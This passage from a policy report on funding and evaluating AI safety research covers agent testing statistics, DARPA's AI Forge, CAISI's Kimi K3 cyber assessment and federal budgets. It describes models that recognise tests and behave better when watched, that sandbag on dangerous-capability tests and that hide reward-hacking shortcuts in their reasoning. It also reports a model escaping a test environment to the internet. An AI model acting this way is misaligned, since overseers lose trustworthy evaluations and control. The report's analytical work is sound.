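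Knowing what causes a failure can also make long tasks easier to test. Suppose an agent ships the wrong parts only if it misreads an order, then skips a stock check, then gets no warning from the warehouse system. If the chances of these errors are 2%, 2% and 2.5%, each measured in runs where the earlier steps have already gone wrong, the chance of all three is 1 in 100,000. Testers can estimate each chance from a few thousand replays that start just before that step, instead of waiting for the whole failure to happen. Engineers use similar methods to simulate rare accidents. The estimate is too low if the agent can also ship the wrong parts in a way the testers don't know about.

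An attacker who knows the cause can build it into every article. The rarity of such reports then no longer helps, and the limit returns to 1%. A model update may also create a new cause. In both cases, the office needs to limit what a failure can do, whatever caused it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. DARPA's AI Forge guide treats it as one reason that current benchmarks predict real performance poorly. A model might detect a test from an invented company name, unusually tidy files or a password left in plain view. It could then behave more carefully without planning to deceive anyone, if training rewarded careful behaviour in situations that look like tests.

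Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 300 trials without a failure, only 30 provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit that testers can place on the failure rate rises from 1% to almost 10%. If the model recognises every test, more trials provide no evidence about real use. Testers usually don't know what share of tests a model recognises.

Researchers can estimate how test cues affect a model's behaviour by changing only those cues. They might run 500 tasks twice, once with typical test details and once with details from real records. If the model takes a forbidden shortcut in two of the artificial versions and 15 of the realistic ones, the ordinary test understates the problem by a factor of at least seven, because the model may have recognised some of the realistic versions as tests too.

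Researchers can also use interpretability methods to look for activations that occur when a model recognises that it is being tested. If they find any, they can suppress them, rerun the test and see whether the model behaves worse. Because such interventions are weak evidence about normal use, testers should also keep checking real outputs after release and compare the error rate with the pre-release rate.

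Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite problem, because a model that underperforms looks safer than it is. A model that scored below the threshold on the NSA's benchmark, for whatever reason, would not undergo the 30-day review. Passing such a test proves that a model has the ability, but a model may fail only because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

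### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It brings together test results and other evidence that no single test could provide. For the summarising tool, the main claim might be that fewer than one in 1,000 summaries that reach a commander contain an invented fact:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
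|---|---|---|
| The model invents facts in at most 1% of drafts | 300 checked drafts without an error | A software update or a new kind of report |
| Analysts catch at least 95% of invented facts | A trial with planted errors | Analysts who come to trust the tool too much |
| Hidden instructions can't make the tool leak reports | Limits on its access, tested by a red team | New permissions for the tool |
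| The office will notice if errors increase | Monthly checks of a random sample | A sample too small to show the change |

The first two claims together give a rate of 1% × 5%, or one in 2,000, which is well below the target. But the calculation assumes that analysts catch the model's inventions as often as they catch the planted ones. If the model's inventions are so plausible that analysts miss 40% of them, the rate rises to one in 250, and the main claim fails. Research on which false statements people overlook would therefore matter as much to this office as research on the model.

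An assurance case also shows where different kinds of research fit. A probe might support the claim about monitoring, and a mathematical proof might support the claim about access. Funders could usefully ask applicants which claim in an assurance case their result would support, and what supports that claim now.

Assurance cases are risky because the person who wants approval usually writes them. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review later found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was already safe. An agency that relies on assurance cases should pay an independent reviewer to look for what they leave out.

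### AI Forge's challenge on predictive evaluation

DARPA wants tests whose results "credibly predict" how an agent will perform in use, as evidence for such a case. It criticises current benchmarks as static and observational, meaning that testers set fixed tasks and watch. It asks instead for tests in which testers intervene partway through a task. They might cut off a data source, make a tool return errors or contradict an earlier order, and then record what the agent does next.

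The challenge also covers simulated settings where the agent's actions affect later events, benchmarks that keep changing so developers can't train for them, and red teams that look for deception and shifting goals. Finally, DARPA asks for estimates of rare catastrophic failures rather than average performance. The calculations above suggest this will be the hardest part, since it probably requires some knowledge of causes.

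A funder can judge such work by having each team write down its predictions before anyone uses the system. Here a conventional benchmark gives one error rate for a model, while a research team predicts a separate rate for each office:

| Office | Benchmark | Team's prediction | Observed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 3% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Field reports | 3% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Translated documents | 3% | 6% | 5% |

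The benchmark is off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 0.5 for the team's predictions. More usefully, officials would have known from the team's predictions not to use the model for translated documents.

The guide promises university teams access to models and computing power, but someone also has to supply records of failures in real offices, which would be at least as valuable for this challenge. Without those records, researchers can only show that one laboratory test predicts another.

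### From a university benchmark to a federal test and back

The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how research and testing can inform each other. It relied on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets, from reproducing a crash to the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice on the target. Testers can therefore tell a model that makes no progress from one that stops one step short of that outcome.

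Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target for any of the 41 flaws tested, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. Even if the flaws were a random sample, zero successes in 41 tries would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 7%. The uncertainty is greater because all 41 flaws come from one piece of software.

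The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, but it proves that the model can complete the attack. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone gives it a way in, a conclusion the average alone would not have supported.

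The institutes compared models across benchmarks using a statistical model of model ability and task difficulty, like the one NIST recommends. On their scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves half the tasks would solve 91% with 400 more points. Kimi K3's score had a wider margin of error than the others because it was based only on ExploitBench.

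The evaluation in turn raised questions for researchers, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker. A research team could add defenders to half the runs and measure how much the results fall. If strong models complete two fewer steps and weak ones complete ten fewer, the present test understates the gap between them.

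Testing Kimi K3 also exposed a weakness in test environments. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department that the model had escaped from one in August and reached the open internet (Khanna (2026)). In AI Forge's containment challenge, DARPA suggests that researchers study systems that hold only the riskiest actions for approval and check the rest afterwards, because checking every action before an agent takes it may be too slow. Testers could use a better containment system on the next model as soon as the system was ready, and they would be the first to find out if it failed.

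### Attacking whole military systems

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme brings research on attacks closer to operational conditions. It is building a red team to assess AI-enabled military systems, such as autonomous ground and air vehicles. The team combines attacks on AI models with physical, cyber and electronic-warfare methods, because an enemy would use more than one kind of attack.

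Laboratory results can change a great deal in operational testing. For example, a printed pattern might hide a truck from an image classifier in 80% of photographs, but dust, distance and a second sensor might reduce that to 10% on a real drone. A researcher who saw only the lower figure might stop studying the attack. But if the red team also jams the second sensor, the drone has to rely on its camera, and the pattern works again. Testing the pattern and the jamming separately would miss this combined effect.

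SABER's findings would help university researchers decide which attacks to study, but the military can't publish the weaknesses of equipment in service. It could still release the type of attack, the conditions and the size of the effect without naming the vehicle. In the example above, researchers could start a project knowing only that the system resisted an attack until one sensor was jammed.

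### Testing first or understanding first

Those who would put testing first argue that decisions can't wait, because an agency may have to choose a model this month, and the supplier will have replaced it by the time researchers can explain how it works. There is some support for this view in medicine, where aspirin was on sale for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and where trials without a full theory still save lives. If an agency refuses to decide, the analysts who would have used the tool go on making errors of their own. Officials will also sometimes act before any test is ready, as they did in June when they restricted Anthropic's models, so even a rough test could improve the decision.

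The reply is that drug trials work because next year's patients resemble this year's and a pill acts the same way in a trial as outside it. Neither condition is certain to hold for an AI model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, for instance, describes a training run in which the model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts less often while its solutions showed more signs of them. A misleading pass can do more harm than no test, because people stop checking a system they believe is safe. On this view, agencies should first learn what makes models fail, so they know what to vary in a test and how far to trust the result.

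Researchers often don't know what to explain until testers find it. CAISI read the logs of its own evaluations and learned from them, rather than from a theory, how agents cheat. Officials can act on incomplete evidence if they limit the scope of the decision. They might allow an AI tool for routine news summaries, have an analyst check each summary, and withdraw the tool if errors exceed a set level.

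Which side is right depends mostly on how rare failures have to be. An agency can divide three by the number of realistic trials it can run and compare the result with the failure rate it can accept. An office that can run 3,000 trials and accept one error in 100 should test now without waiting for the theory. If it can accept only one in 100,000, it can't run enough trials to tell whether the system is that reliable. It then needs a well-supported explanation of what causes the failures, or a firm limit on the damage they can do. Foundational research is the only source of such an explanation, and often of such a limit.

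### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

Tests can guide research only if researchers hear about the results. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal relied on unnamed sources, and CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that numerous agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, a statement that neither confirms nor denies the instruction.

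Members of both parties took the report seriously. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd (2026)). In August, Khanna asked for the reasons for the block. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan required it to study those models and publish where appropriate.

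CAISI kept publishing after the Journal's report. Its assessment of Kimi K3 appeared six weeks later, and its draft guidance on measuring uplift followed in November. But the assessment is of a Chinese model and includes the leading American ones only for comparison, and the guidance is about methods. This pattern could reflect either a pause that applied mainly to American models or a general pause that officials soon relaxed.

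The secrecy began before June. CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 also covered Chinese models. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Lifting the reported pause would therefore not, by itself, make most of the 40 evaluations public.

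### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help someone else do the same. Developers could train on published test questions. If they knew that a score of 60 triggered a government review, they might submit a version that scored 59. Companies may also refuse to hand over unreleased models if they expect a report to reveal their trade secrets. Even with secrecy, the government's store of models and test results is a target for spies.

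One drawback is that mistakes in the tests are harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take up scarce time in a 30-day review, but the assessors could examine the benchmark before any model arrives.

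Other drawbacks affect people outside the process. Smaller companies can't tell whether their next model will be covered. Businesses miss warnings about unsafe products. Budd argues that open findings help later researchers. A university team can't improve a benchmark it isn't allowed to see, and it may spend a year studying a failure that government testers already know is rare.

Much of the information that needs protection is specific, such as working attacks, test questions, model weights and the exact threshold. Researchers mostly need other information, such as the kind of task, the number of trials, the margin of error and how the test itself went wrong. The Kimi K3 assessment provides much of this without including a usable attack. CAISI could publish similar reports on American models once their makers have had time to fix the flaws.

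There is less reason to keep the voluntary framework secret. Trump's order requires a classified benchmarking process but doesn't classify the framework, as Axios noted in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Publishing the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts and how companies can dispute a result would help an attacker very little, and it would let researchers, companies and Congress judge whether the reviews have enough time and access to find problems. Before each evaluation begins, agencies should also decide what they will publish, because afterwards both the developer and the government may have reasons to hide a bad result.

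## Choosing an agency, a form of funding and a budget

An agency that has decided to fund research on tracing an AI agent's failure to its cause could give a university group a multi-year grant, sign a one-year contract through DARPA, or offer a prize to whoever finds the most causes planted in advance. The choice affects how soon the work starts, how long a team can pursue an idea that isn't working yet, who decides when to stop, and how much of the result other people can see.

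### Forms of funding

The sizes in this table are examples, and real awards vary a great deal.

| Form of funding | Example of size and length | Who steers the work | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF grant | Several hundred thousand dollars, three years | The researchers | Questions about why models behave as they do |
| NSF centre | $30 million, five years | The researchers, with reviews by NSF | Work that needs shared tools and several disciplines |
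| DARPA programme | Millions of dollars per team, three years in two phases | A DARPA programme manager | A hard target that someone can measure |
| DARPA pitch-day award | Up to $400,000, nine months | A DARPA programme manager | A quick check of a risky idea |
| NIST cooperative agreement | $6 million for one university centre | NIST staff and the university together | Methods of measurement |
| Energy Department laboratory | Several years | The department and the laboratory | Secret work or very large computations |
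| Prize | Millions of dollars, paid at the end | The competitors | A goal that judges can score |

NSF asks outside scientists to rate proposals. After making a grant, it mostly lets the researchers set the direction and expects them to publish. This freedom is useful for foundational research, because discoveries can't be scheduled. The drawback is that projects are slow to start, since a decision often takes about six months and the group may then need several more to hire students. NSF also funds larger efforts, and is spending $90 million over five years on three new Science and Technology Centers, or about $6 million a year for each.

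DARPA keeps much more control. Its programme managers set targets and can drop a team that misses them, as in AI Quantified, which has two 18-month phases. This control helps if the targets measure the right thing, but if they don't, every team works towards the same wrong goal. DARPA also makes small, fast awards, including "seedlings" of six to nine months that are meant to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt" (DARPA, 2025). In one competition, listed on the University of Illinois' *DARPA Defense Sciences Office Pitch Day* page, abstracts were due in October 2025 and full applications from invited teams were due 11 weeks later.

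A cooperative agreement is a grant in which the agency's own staff take a substantial part in the work. NIST used one in 2024 to set up a centre for AI measurement at Carnegie Mellon University. Members of NIST's AI Consortium sign a different kind of agreement, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST expects them to work with its staff too. But under a CRADA, a federal laboratory may contribute people and equipment and may not pay its partners, so a university can't get money for student salaries by joining the consortium.

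The Energy Department's laboratories have supercomputers, secure buildings and staff with security clearances, so they are well suited to studying questions such as whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon. Much of that work can't be published, so it adds less to public knowledge than a university project that costs the same.

With a prize, the government pays only for success. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, paid $4 million to the team whose system was best at finding and repairing software flaws. If 40 teams each spend $300,000 competing for a $4 million prize, the government gets $12 million of work for $4 million. But most teams earn nothing, and groups without savings can't enter. Competitors will also exploit any loophole in the scoring. A contest to find planted causes of failure could work well, but judges would struggle to score a theory of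 why agents fail.

Foundations can share the cost of a federal programme. In 2023 NSF ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the foundation Open Philanthropy and awarded $10.9 million in the first round. A foundation can decide within weeks and support subjects that an administration dislikes. However, only a few foundations pay for much AI safety research, and they tend to share views about which dangers matter. A joint programme also achieves less than it appears to if the foundation would have paid for the same projects anyway.

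### How AI Forge is organised

AI Forge has the short deadlines of a DARPA award but puts an intermediary between the agency and the universities. In its June 2026 announcement, DARPA described a forum of universities, companies and agencies that would "fund, guide, and manage" the projects. AI Forge's programme manager, Matthew Marge, argued that companies have the models and computing power, universities do foundational research and train people, and some research needs both.

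Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's website. DARPA's public pages don't name the nonprofit. Riverside publishes each call for proposals and collects the entries. A Governing Council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and then chooses which ones to fund. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and 12 months later the teams demonstrate their results to the council. GovSignals lists the government sponsors and the universities but doesn't name the companies or the members of the council.

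Riverside also does research for DARPA, and in October it announced that it had won DARPA funding to develop a radar sensor with Oklahoma State University (Riverside Research, 2026). Few organisations could run such a programme without ties like these, and the council's role limits what Riverside can do for a partner. Riverside should still tell applicants which universities it works with, because it handles their entries and negotiates their terms.

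The main rules for applicants are:

- Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge.
- The project's leader must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on it.
- National laboratories and other federally funded research centres may not take part.
- Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence.

Limiting each university to one abstract keeps the review small and gives lesser-known universities a fair chance. But a university with 30 AI research groups gets only one entry, the same as a university with two, and its second-best idea may be better than the best idea elsewhere. Researchers can partly get around this by joining another university's team. Excluding the national laboratories is harder to compensate for, because they know a lot about testing dangerous systems in secure conditions. An agency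 that wants their help has to pay for it separately.

Foreign researchers may join a team but not lead it, and they need approval before the pitch. These rules will exclude some strong candidates, since many AI researchers at American universities come from abroad.

### What AI Forge has done so far

DARPA published its request for information on 1 June 2026 and gave universities three weeks to reply. It received nearly 130 responses, according to its programme page. By late August the first call for proposals had closed, and GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions but no active projects. GovSignals says that the schedule of the next call will appear on the forum's portal and that further calls should follow about every six months. Public sources had reported no awards or total budget by early December.

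DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information, gives a budget range of "$750K to $3M or higher" for projects of up to a year, with several awards each year. But the first call capped project budgets at $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing.

As a rough guess, if "several" means six to ten awards, the first year's projects will cost $4.5 million to $15 million, plus computing and administration. The higher figure is about 2% of what NSF invests in AI research each year. If most of the 129 institutions apply and eight win, about one in 16 will succeed.

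Revising the list of challenges every six months makes it hard to train people. A doctoral student who starts on an AI Forge project and takes five years to finish will see about ten revisions, and the project will pay for only the first year.

### Access to models and computing

Universities can do some research on large models with their own money, but the cost rises very quickly with size. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The largest model in the poisoning experiments had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens:

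6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² calculations

If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, this takes about 14,000 hours on one chip. At $2.50 an hour, that costs about $35,000, which a well-funded group could pay. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, needs 10,000 times as many calculations and costs about $350 million. The poisoning study also needed 72 models, because an experiment requires more than one training run. So academics can discover an effect in small models, but they usually depend on a company to find out whether it occurs in the largest ones.

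Most safety research uses models that someone else has trained, and there the limit is what the owner lets researchers see:

| Access | What it allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use through an interface | Testing answers, running agents | The model's activations |
| Permission to train the model further | Planting a behaviour to see whether an audit finds it | The change inside the model |
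| The weights | Building probes, switching features on and off | The training data behind a behaviour |
| Weights, training data and saved stages of training | Finding when and why a behaviour arose | Very little |

Academics have only the first two kinds of access to most leading American models, and often only the first. They can download the weights of open models, but a finding about an open model may not apply to the closed model an agency wants to buy.

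AI Forge provides computing or "model credits" in addition to the project's budget, so a team doesn't have to choose between paying a student and paying for a month of computing. Teams estimate how much they need, and there is no fixed ceiling. But credits normally give access to a model's answers, not its activations, and the first cycle provides everything through cloud services. Teams in that cycle can probably test closed models from the outside but will have to use open ones to study a model's internals.

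A company may also replace a model halfway through a project, so nobody can repeat the earlier tests. Its terms of use may forbid the attacks a robustness team has to try. A funder should get permission for these attacks and a written promise that the same version will stay available during the project and for some time afterwards.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to help academics in general. NSF opened it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and companies. Researchers and teachers can apply for time on government supercomputers and commercial clouds, and can also get datasets, models, software and training. An official task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot has been far smaller and has relied partly on company donations. NSF has since announced State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which are meant to widen access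 to computing through partnerships with state and local governments.

The pilot helps groups that lack the chips to run or retrain open models, but it doesn't give them access to closed models. CAISI has tested unreleased models and versions with reduced safeguards. An agency could pay for academics to spend a year there, at little more than the cost of their salaries. They would gain experience they can't get at a university, but would have to accept limits on what they could publish.

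### The fiscal 2027 budget

In April 2026 President Trump asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half and to increase spending on AI at NIST. These are the amounts in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion |
| NIST | $1.85 billion | $0.85 billion |
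| AI work at NIST | $56 million | $73 million |
| CAISI (part of NIST's AI work) | About $11 million | $27 million |

The budget request would cut AI research at NSF less than other subjects. It includes $655 million for AI, compared with about $700 million now. Because NSF's total budget would shrink much more, AI's share of it would rise from about 8% to about 17%.

The cut would still affect AI researchers, because NSF expects to fund only 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. If a proposal takes four weeks to write, scientists would spend about 57 weeks writing for each award NSF makes, up from about 22. Reviewers also find it harder to choose well when they must reject most of the good proposals, and they may favour projects that are less likely to fail.

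Most of the proposed $993 million cut to NIST comes from removing $663 million for one-time projects that Congress added in 2026 and ending a $175 million programme for small manufacturers. CAISI would get $11 million more to evaluate American and foreign systems, and $5 million more to research frontier models and publish evaluations of them. The White House asked for money to publish these evaluations about two months before officials reportedly told CAISI to pause them.

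Congress has not made a final decision. On 13 May the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would give NSF $7 billion, a 20% cut, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). (COSSA represents social scientists, who have a lot to lose from the president's plan.) In its report on the bill, the committee tells NSF to prioritize AI and quantum computing and encourages it to support research on AI's effects on society. COSSA thought the bill unlikely to become law.

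Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) reports that the House bill would give NIST around $1 billion, a cut of $160 million. The cut would be about $850 million compared with the full 2026 budget, so the $160 million figure probably leaves out the one-time projects.

A stopgap law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, funds agencies until 11 December. It lets them spend at the 2026 rate on projects and activities that they carried out in fiscal 2026. The cut to NSF has therefore not taken effect so far, and CAISI has to wait for its increase. AI Forge was already under way in fiscal 2026 and can probably continue, but an agency that wants to start a new programme may have to wait for a full-year budget. Trapnell (2026) reported on 30 November, in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*,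 that senators expect another stopgap lasting until February or March.

### The share that goes to safety

No official figure shows how much of the $2.8 billion requested for federal AI research in fiscal 2026 was for safety, so anyone who wants a percentage has to decide which research counts as safety research.

A narrow count might include only CAISI's $11 million and an assumed $9 million a year for AI Forge, which makes $20 million, or 0.7% of the total. A broad count might include all of NIST's AI work, 15% of NSF's AI research and an assumed $60 million for DARPA's programmes, which makes about $221 million, or 8%. The broad count is 11 times the narrow one, and most of the difference comes from guesses about NSF and DARPA. Both counts also leave out secret work, and both compare amounts spent with a requested total. A claim that the government spends "1%" or "5%" on AI safety therefore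 means little without a definition of what was counted.

NSF could produce a better estimate of the share of its AI awards that fund safety research within a few weeks. Two readers could each sort a random sample of 400 AI awards under a published definition of safety research. If they agreed that 24 met the definition, the share of awards would probably lie between 4% and 9%. They should also report the share of the money, because a few large centres could outweigh hundreds of small grants. Repeating the count every year would show whether the share is growing, even if people disagree about the definition.

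### What $50 million buys

With $50 million for awards, an agency could make any of these choices:

| Size of each award | Number of awards | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 200 | NSF's grant for the National Academies' workshop on AI security |
| $400,000 | 125 | A nine-month DARPA pitch-day award |
| $750,000 | 66 | The smallest AI Forge project |
| $1.5 million | 33 | The cap in AI Forge's first call |
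| $3 million | 16 | A large AI Forge project |
| $30 million | 1, with $20 million left over | An NSF centre for five years |

The same sum would run CAISI for more than four years at its present budget.

If a university adds 50% to a project's direct cost for buildings and administration, a $1.5 million award leaves $1 million for research. That might pay for part of a professor's time, three postdoctoral researchers and four students for a year. If the agency also has to buy computing at $350,000 per project, it can fund 27 such projects instead of 33.

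The best project size depends on how much the chance of success rises with funding. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of producing a method that testers adopt if it gets $750,000, a 12% chance with $1.5 million and a 20% chance with $3 million. With a total budget of about $50 million, the agency can expect 3.3 successes from the smallest projects, 4.0 from the middle size and 3.2 from the largest, so the middle size is best. But if the largest projects had a 30% chance, the agency could expect 4.8 successes from them, and they would be best. Nobody has measured these chances for AI safety research. An agency that is unsure should make awards of several sizes and record which ones succeed.

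The agency can also spend the money in stages. It could give 30 teams $750,000 each for the first year, or $22.5 million in total, and then fund the best six for two more years at $1.5 million a year each, which costs another $18 million. The remaining $9.5 million would pay outside testers to check the results and attack the defences. The agency could not run 33 larger projects at once under this plan, but it could see some results before choosing which teams to keep funding. AI Forge's published procedure has no second stage like this and ends with the demonstration to the council, though universities can apply again in later cycles if their idea fits the new challenges.

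### Company influence

The companies whose models need checking have a large part in AI Forge, and eight of them helped to define its challenges. Universities that answered the request for information agreed that company representatives in the forum might read their submissions. DARPA tells companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". A company might use that chance to favour tests that its own models pass. A professor who depends on a company for access may avoid questions that would embarrass it, and nobody would notice that the research hadn't been done.

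Supporters can reply that without the companies, academics would have to use smaller models and might spend a year repeating work that a company has already done. Open-source licences also stop a company from keeping the results to itself. Several government agencies sponsor the forum and can object if the research starts to serve commercial interests.

These are good reasons to consult companies, but they don't justify giving them a vote on which projects to fund. The council's membership isn't public, so it isn't clear whether companies have a vote. DARPA could settle this by publishing the members' names and the rules on conflicts of interest. It should also guarantee access to several companies' models before anyone sees results, so that no single company can stop a project by withdrawing.

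### Limits on publication

On paper, AI Forge is relatively open for a programme with military sponsors, because it treats its projects as fundamental research, which in federal policy means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Restrictions could still enter through the contracts. DARPA asked universities whether they could handle classified and other controlled information, which contract terms, such as limits on publication, would slow them down, and whether they had ever completed a government subcontract within 30 days. A university trying to move that quickly may accept terms it would normally refuse.

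A company may reasonably delay a paper to repair a flaw or check that the paper doesn't reveal its trade secrets, but a review with no end date or no stated grounds is a danger. A funder can require reviewers to finish within 90 days and limit what they remove to specified items, such as the text of a working attack. It can also bar them from holding back a paper because of a negative result.

NSF grants normally leave publication to the researchers, though readers may have to pay for the papers. The House committee wants NSF to pause new rules on free public access until the White House repeals a 2022 memo that called for such access. A pause would matter less in AI than in most sciences, because AI researchers usually post free copies of their papers.

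### Unstable funding

A student who begins a doctorate in 2026 needs funding that lasts until 2031, which is hard to count on at present. Besides the proposed cuts, funding for parts of the government lapsed twice in 2026. In April President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which governs NSF, and the seats were still empty in July. An executive order of August 2025 also requires senior political appointees to review discretionary grants. Researchers who find this too uncertain can move to an AI company, where they can earn much more but some of what they learn will stay private.

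Short projects arguably suit unstable times, because a one-year team can finish before the next budget dispute. Short awards also make it easy to stop work that isn't succeeding, and Congress often rejects the deepest cuts a president proposes. These points make a reasonable case for AI Forge as one programme among several. But short awards don't suit questions that take five years to answer, and they shift the risk from the agency to students, who have to find new support each time an award ends.

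An agency can protect long projects from later budget cuts by paying for them in full at the start. Suppose it has $50 million this year and wants to make five-year grants of $3 million each. If it pays in yearly instalments of $600,000, it can start 83 grants, but it will need another $199 million from later budgets to finish them. If it pays in full, it can start only 16, but it won't need later budgets to finish them. Grants paid in full can still be cancelled, and NSF cancelled more than a thousand active grants in 2025. Sharing the funding with a foundation adds some security because the foundation's income doesn't depend on Congress, and a written agreement could commit the foundation to supporting the students for a year if the federal money stops.

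## Judging whether a programme worked

Congress or the White House will eventually ask what a research programme achieved. The full results of foundational research may not be clear for ten years, but an agency usually has to decide whether to renew a programme after two or three. It therefore needs reliable evidence that it can collect early.

### Outputs, use and effect

Suppose NSF pays a university group to build a detector for invented facts. The group's outputs are two papers, the released code and three doctoral students it trained. The detector is in use if the intelligence office then runs it on every summary, and it has an effect if fewer invented facts reach commanders as a result. A better understanding of failures is also an effect, for instance if testers can now predict which reports will cause errors.

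| Level | Good evidence | Weak evidence | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Results that others have repeated, code that a stranger can run, trained people and where they work now | A count of papers | 1 year |
| Use | A named tester or developer who runs the method in routine work without the team's help | Downloads, citations, delivery of software to another agency | 2 to 3 years |
| Effect | A comparison of failures with and without the method | Fewer reported failures than last year | 3 to 10 years |

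The times are rough guesses. The comparison in the last row matters because other things change too. Suppose four invented facts a month got past the office's analysts before it installed the detector, and only one a month did a year later. Over the same year, the supplier replaced the model, and similar offices without the detector went from four a month to two. The new model probably accounts for two of the three errors avoided each month, and the detector for one.

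An agency can estimate what a whole programme added by comparing the funded groups with applicants who narrowly missed an award. If eight of ten funded groups produce a usable method within three years, but six of the ten groups just below the cut do too, the grants made much less difference than the eight successes suggest. With so few groups, the difference could also be due to chance, so the agency would have to pool results from several funding rounds. Before it announces the winners, it also has to ask applicants for permission to follow their work.

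Federal agencies seldom collect evidence of this kind. The Wilson Center's review of the AI Action Plan found the record strongest on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document. CAISI has published several evaluations of models, but the public record doesn't yet show how agencies use these evaluations in procurement or other decisions. The review also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. A research funder will probably have to pay someone to find out who uses its results.

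### Explainable AI

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021. According to its official page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme aimed to produce models that were easier to explain but still accurate, and to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them. Eleven teams worked on problems in intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. The page doesn't list the programme's cost.

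DARPA first planned to test the teams on common problems set by a government evaluator. It later decided that it would learn more from a wider variety of problems, and the Naval Research Laboratory scored the design of each team's user study instead. This change probably improved the studies, but it meant that nobody could say which team's explanations worked best.

The teams tested their work on about 12,700 people, 1,900 of them supervised by researchers, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the DARPA manager who ran the programme in its later years. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and they helped more when the AI was wrong. The effort of reading an explanation could also make performance worse.

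*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a careful test of an AI helper and its explanations. People played a small game based on StarCraft II, first alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper and explanations of its actions. They could choose when to use the helper, so they had a reason to learn its weaknesses. The design separates the benefit of the helper from the benefit of the explanations. It works best with a control group that plays every round without explanations, since practice alone could raise the last score.

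Users' satisfaction and automated scores are poor substitutes for such a test. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used a chess-teaching assistant to support their claim that most explanations raise users' satisfaction regardless of their quality. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier. Automated measures of a map's quality typically disagreed with the results of studies in which people used the maps. Even so, MIT Lincoln Laboratory has reported that researchers often don't test explainable AI on people.

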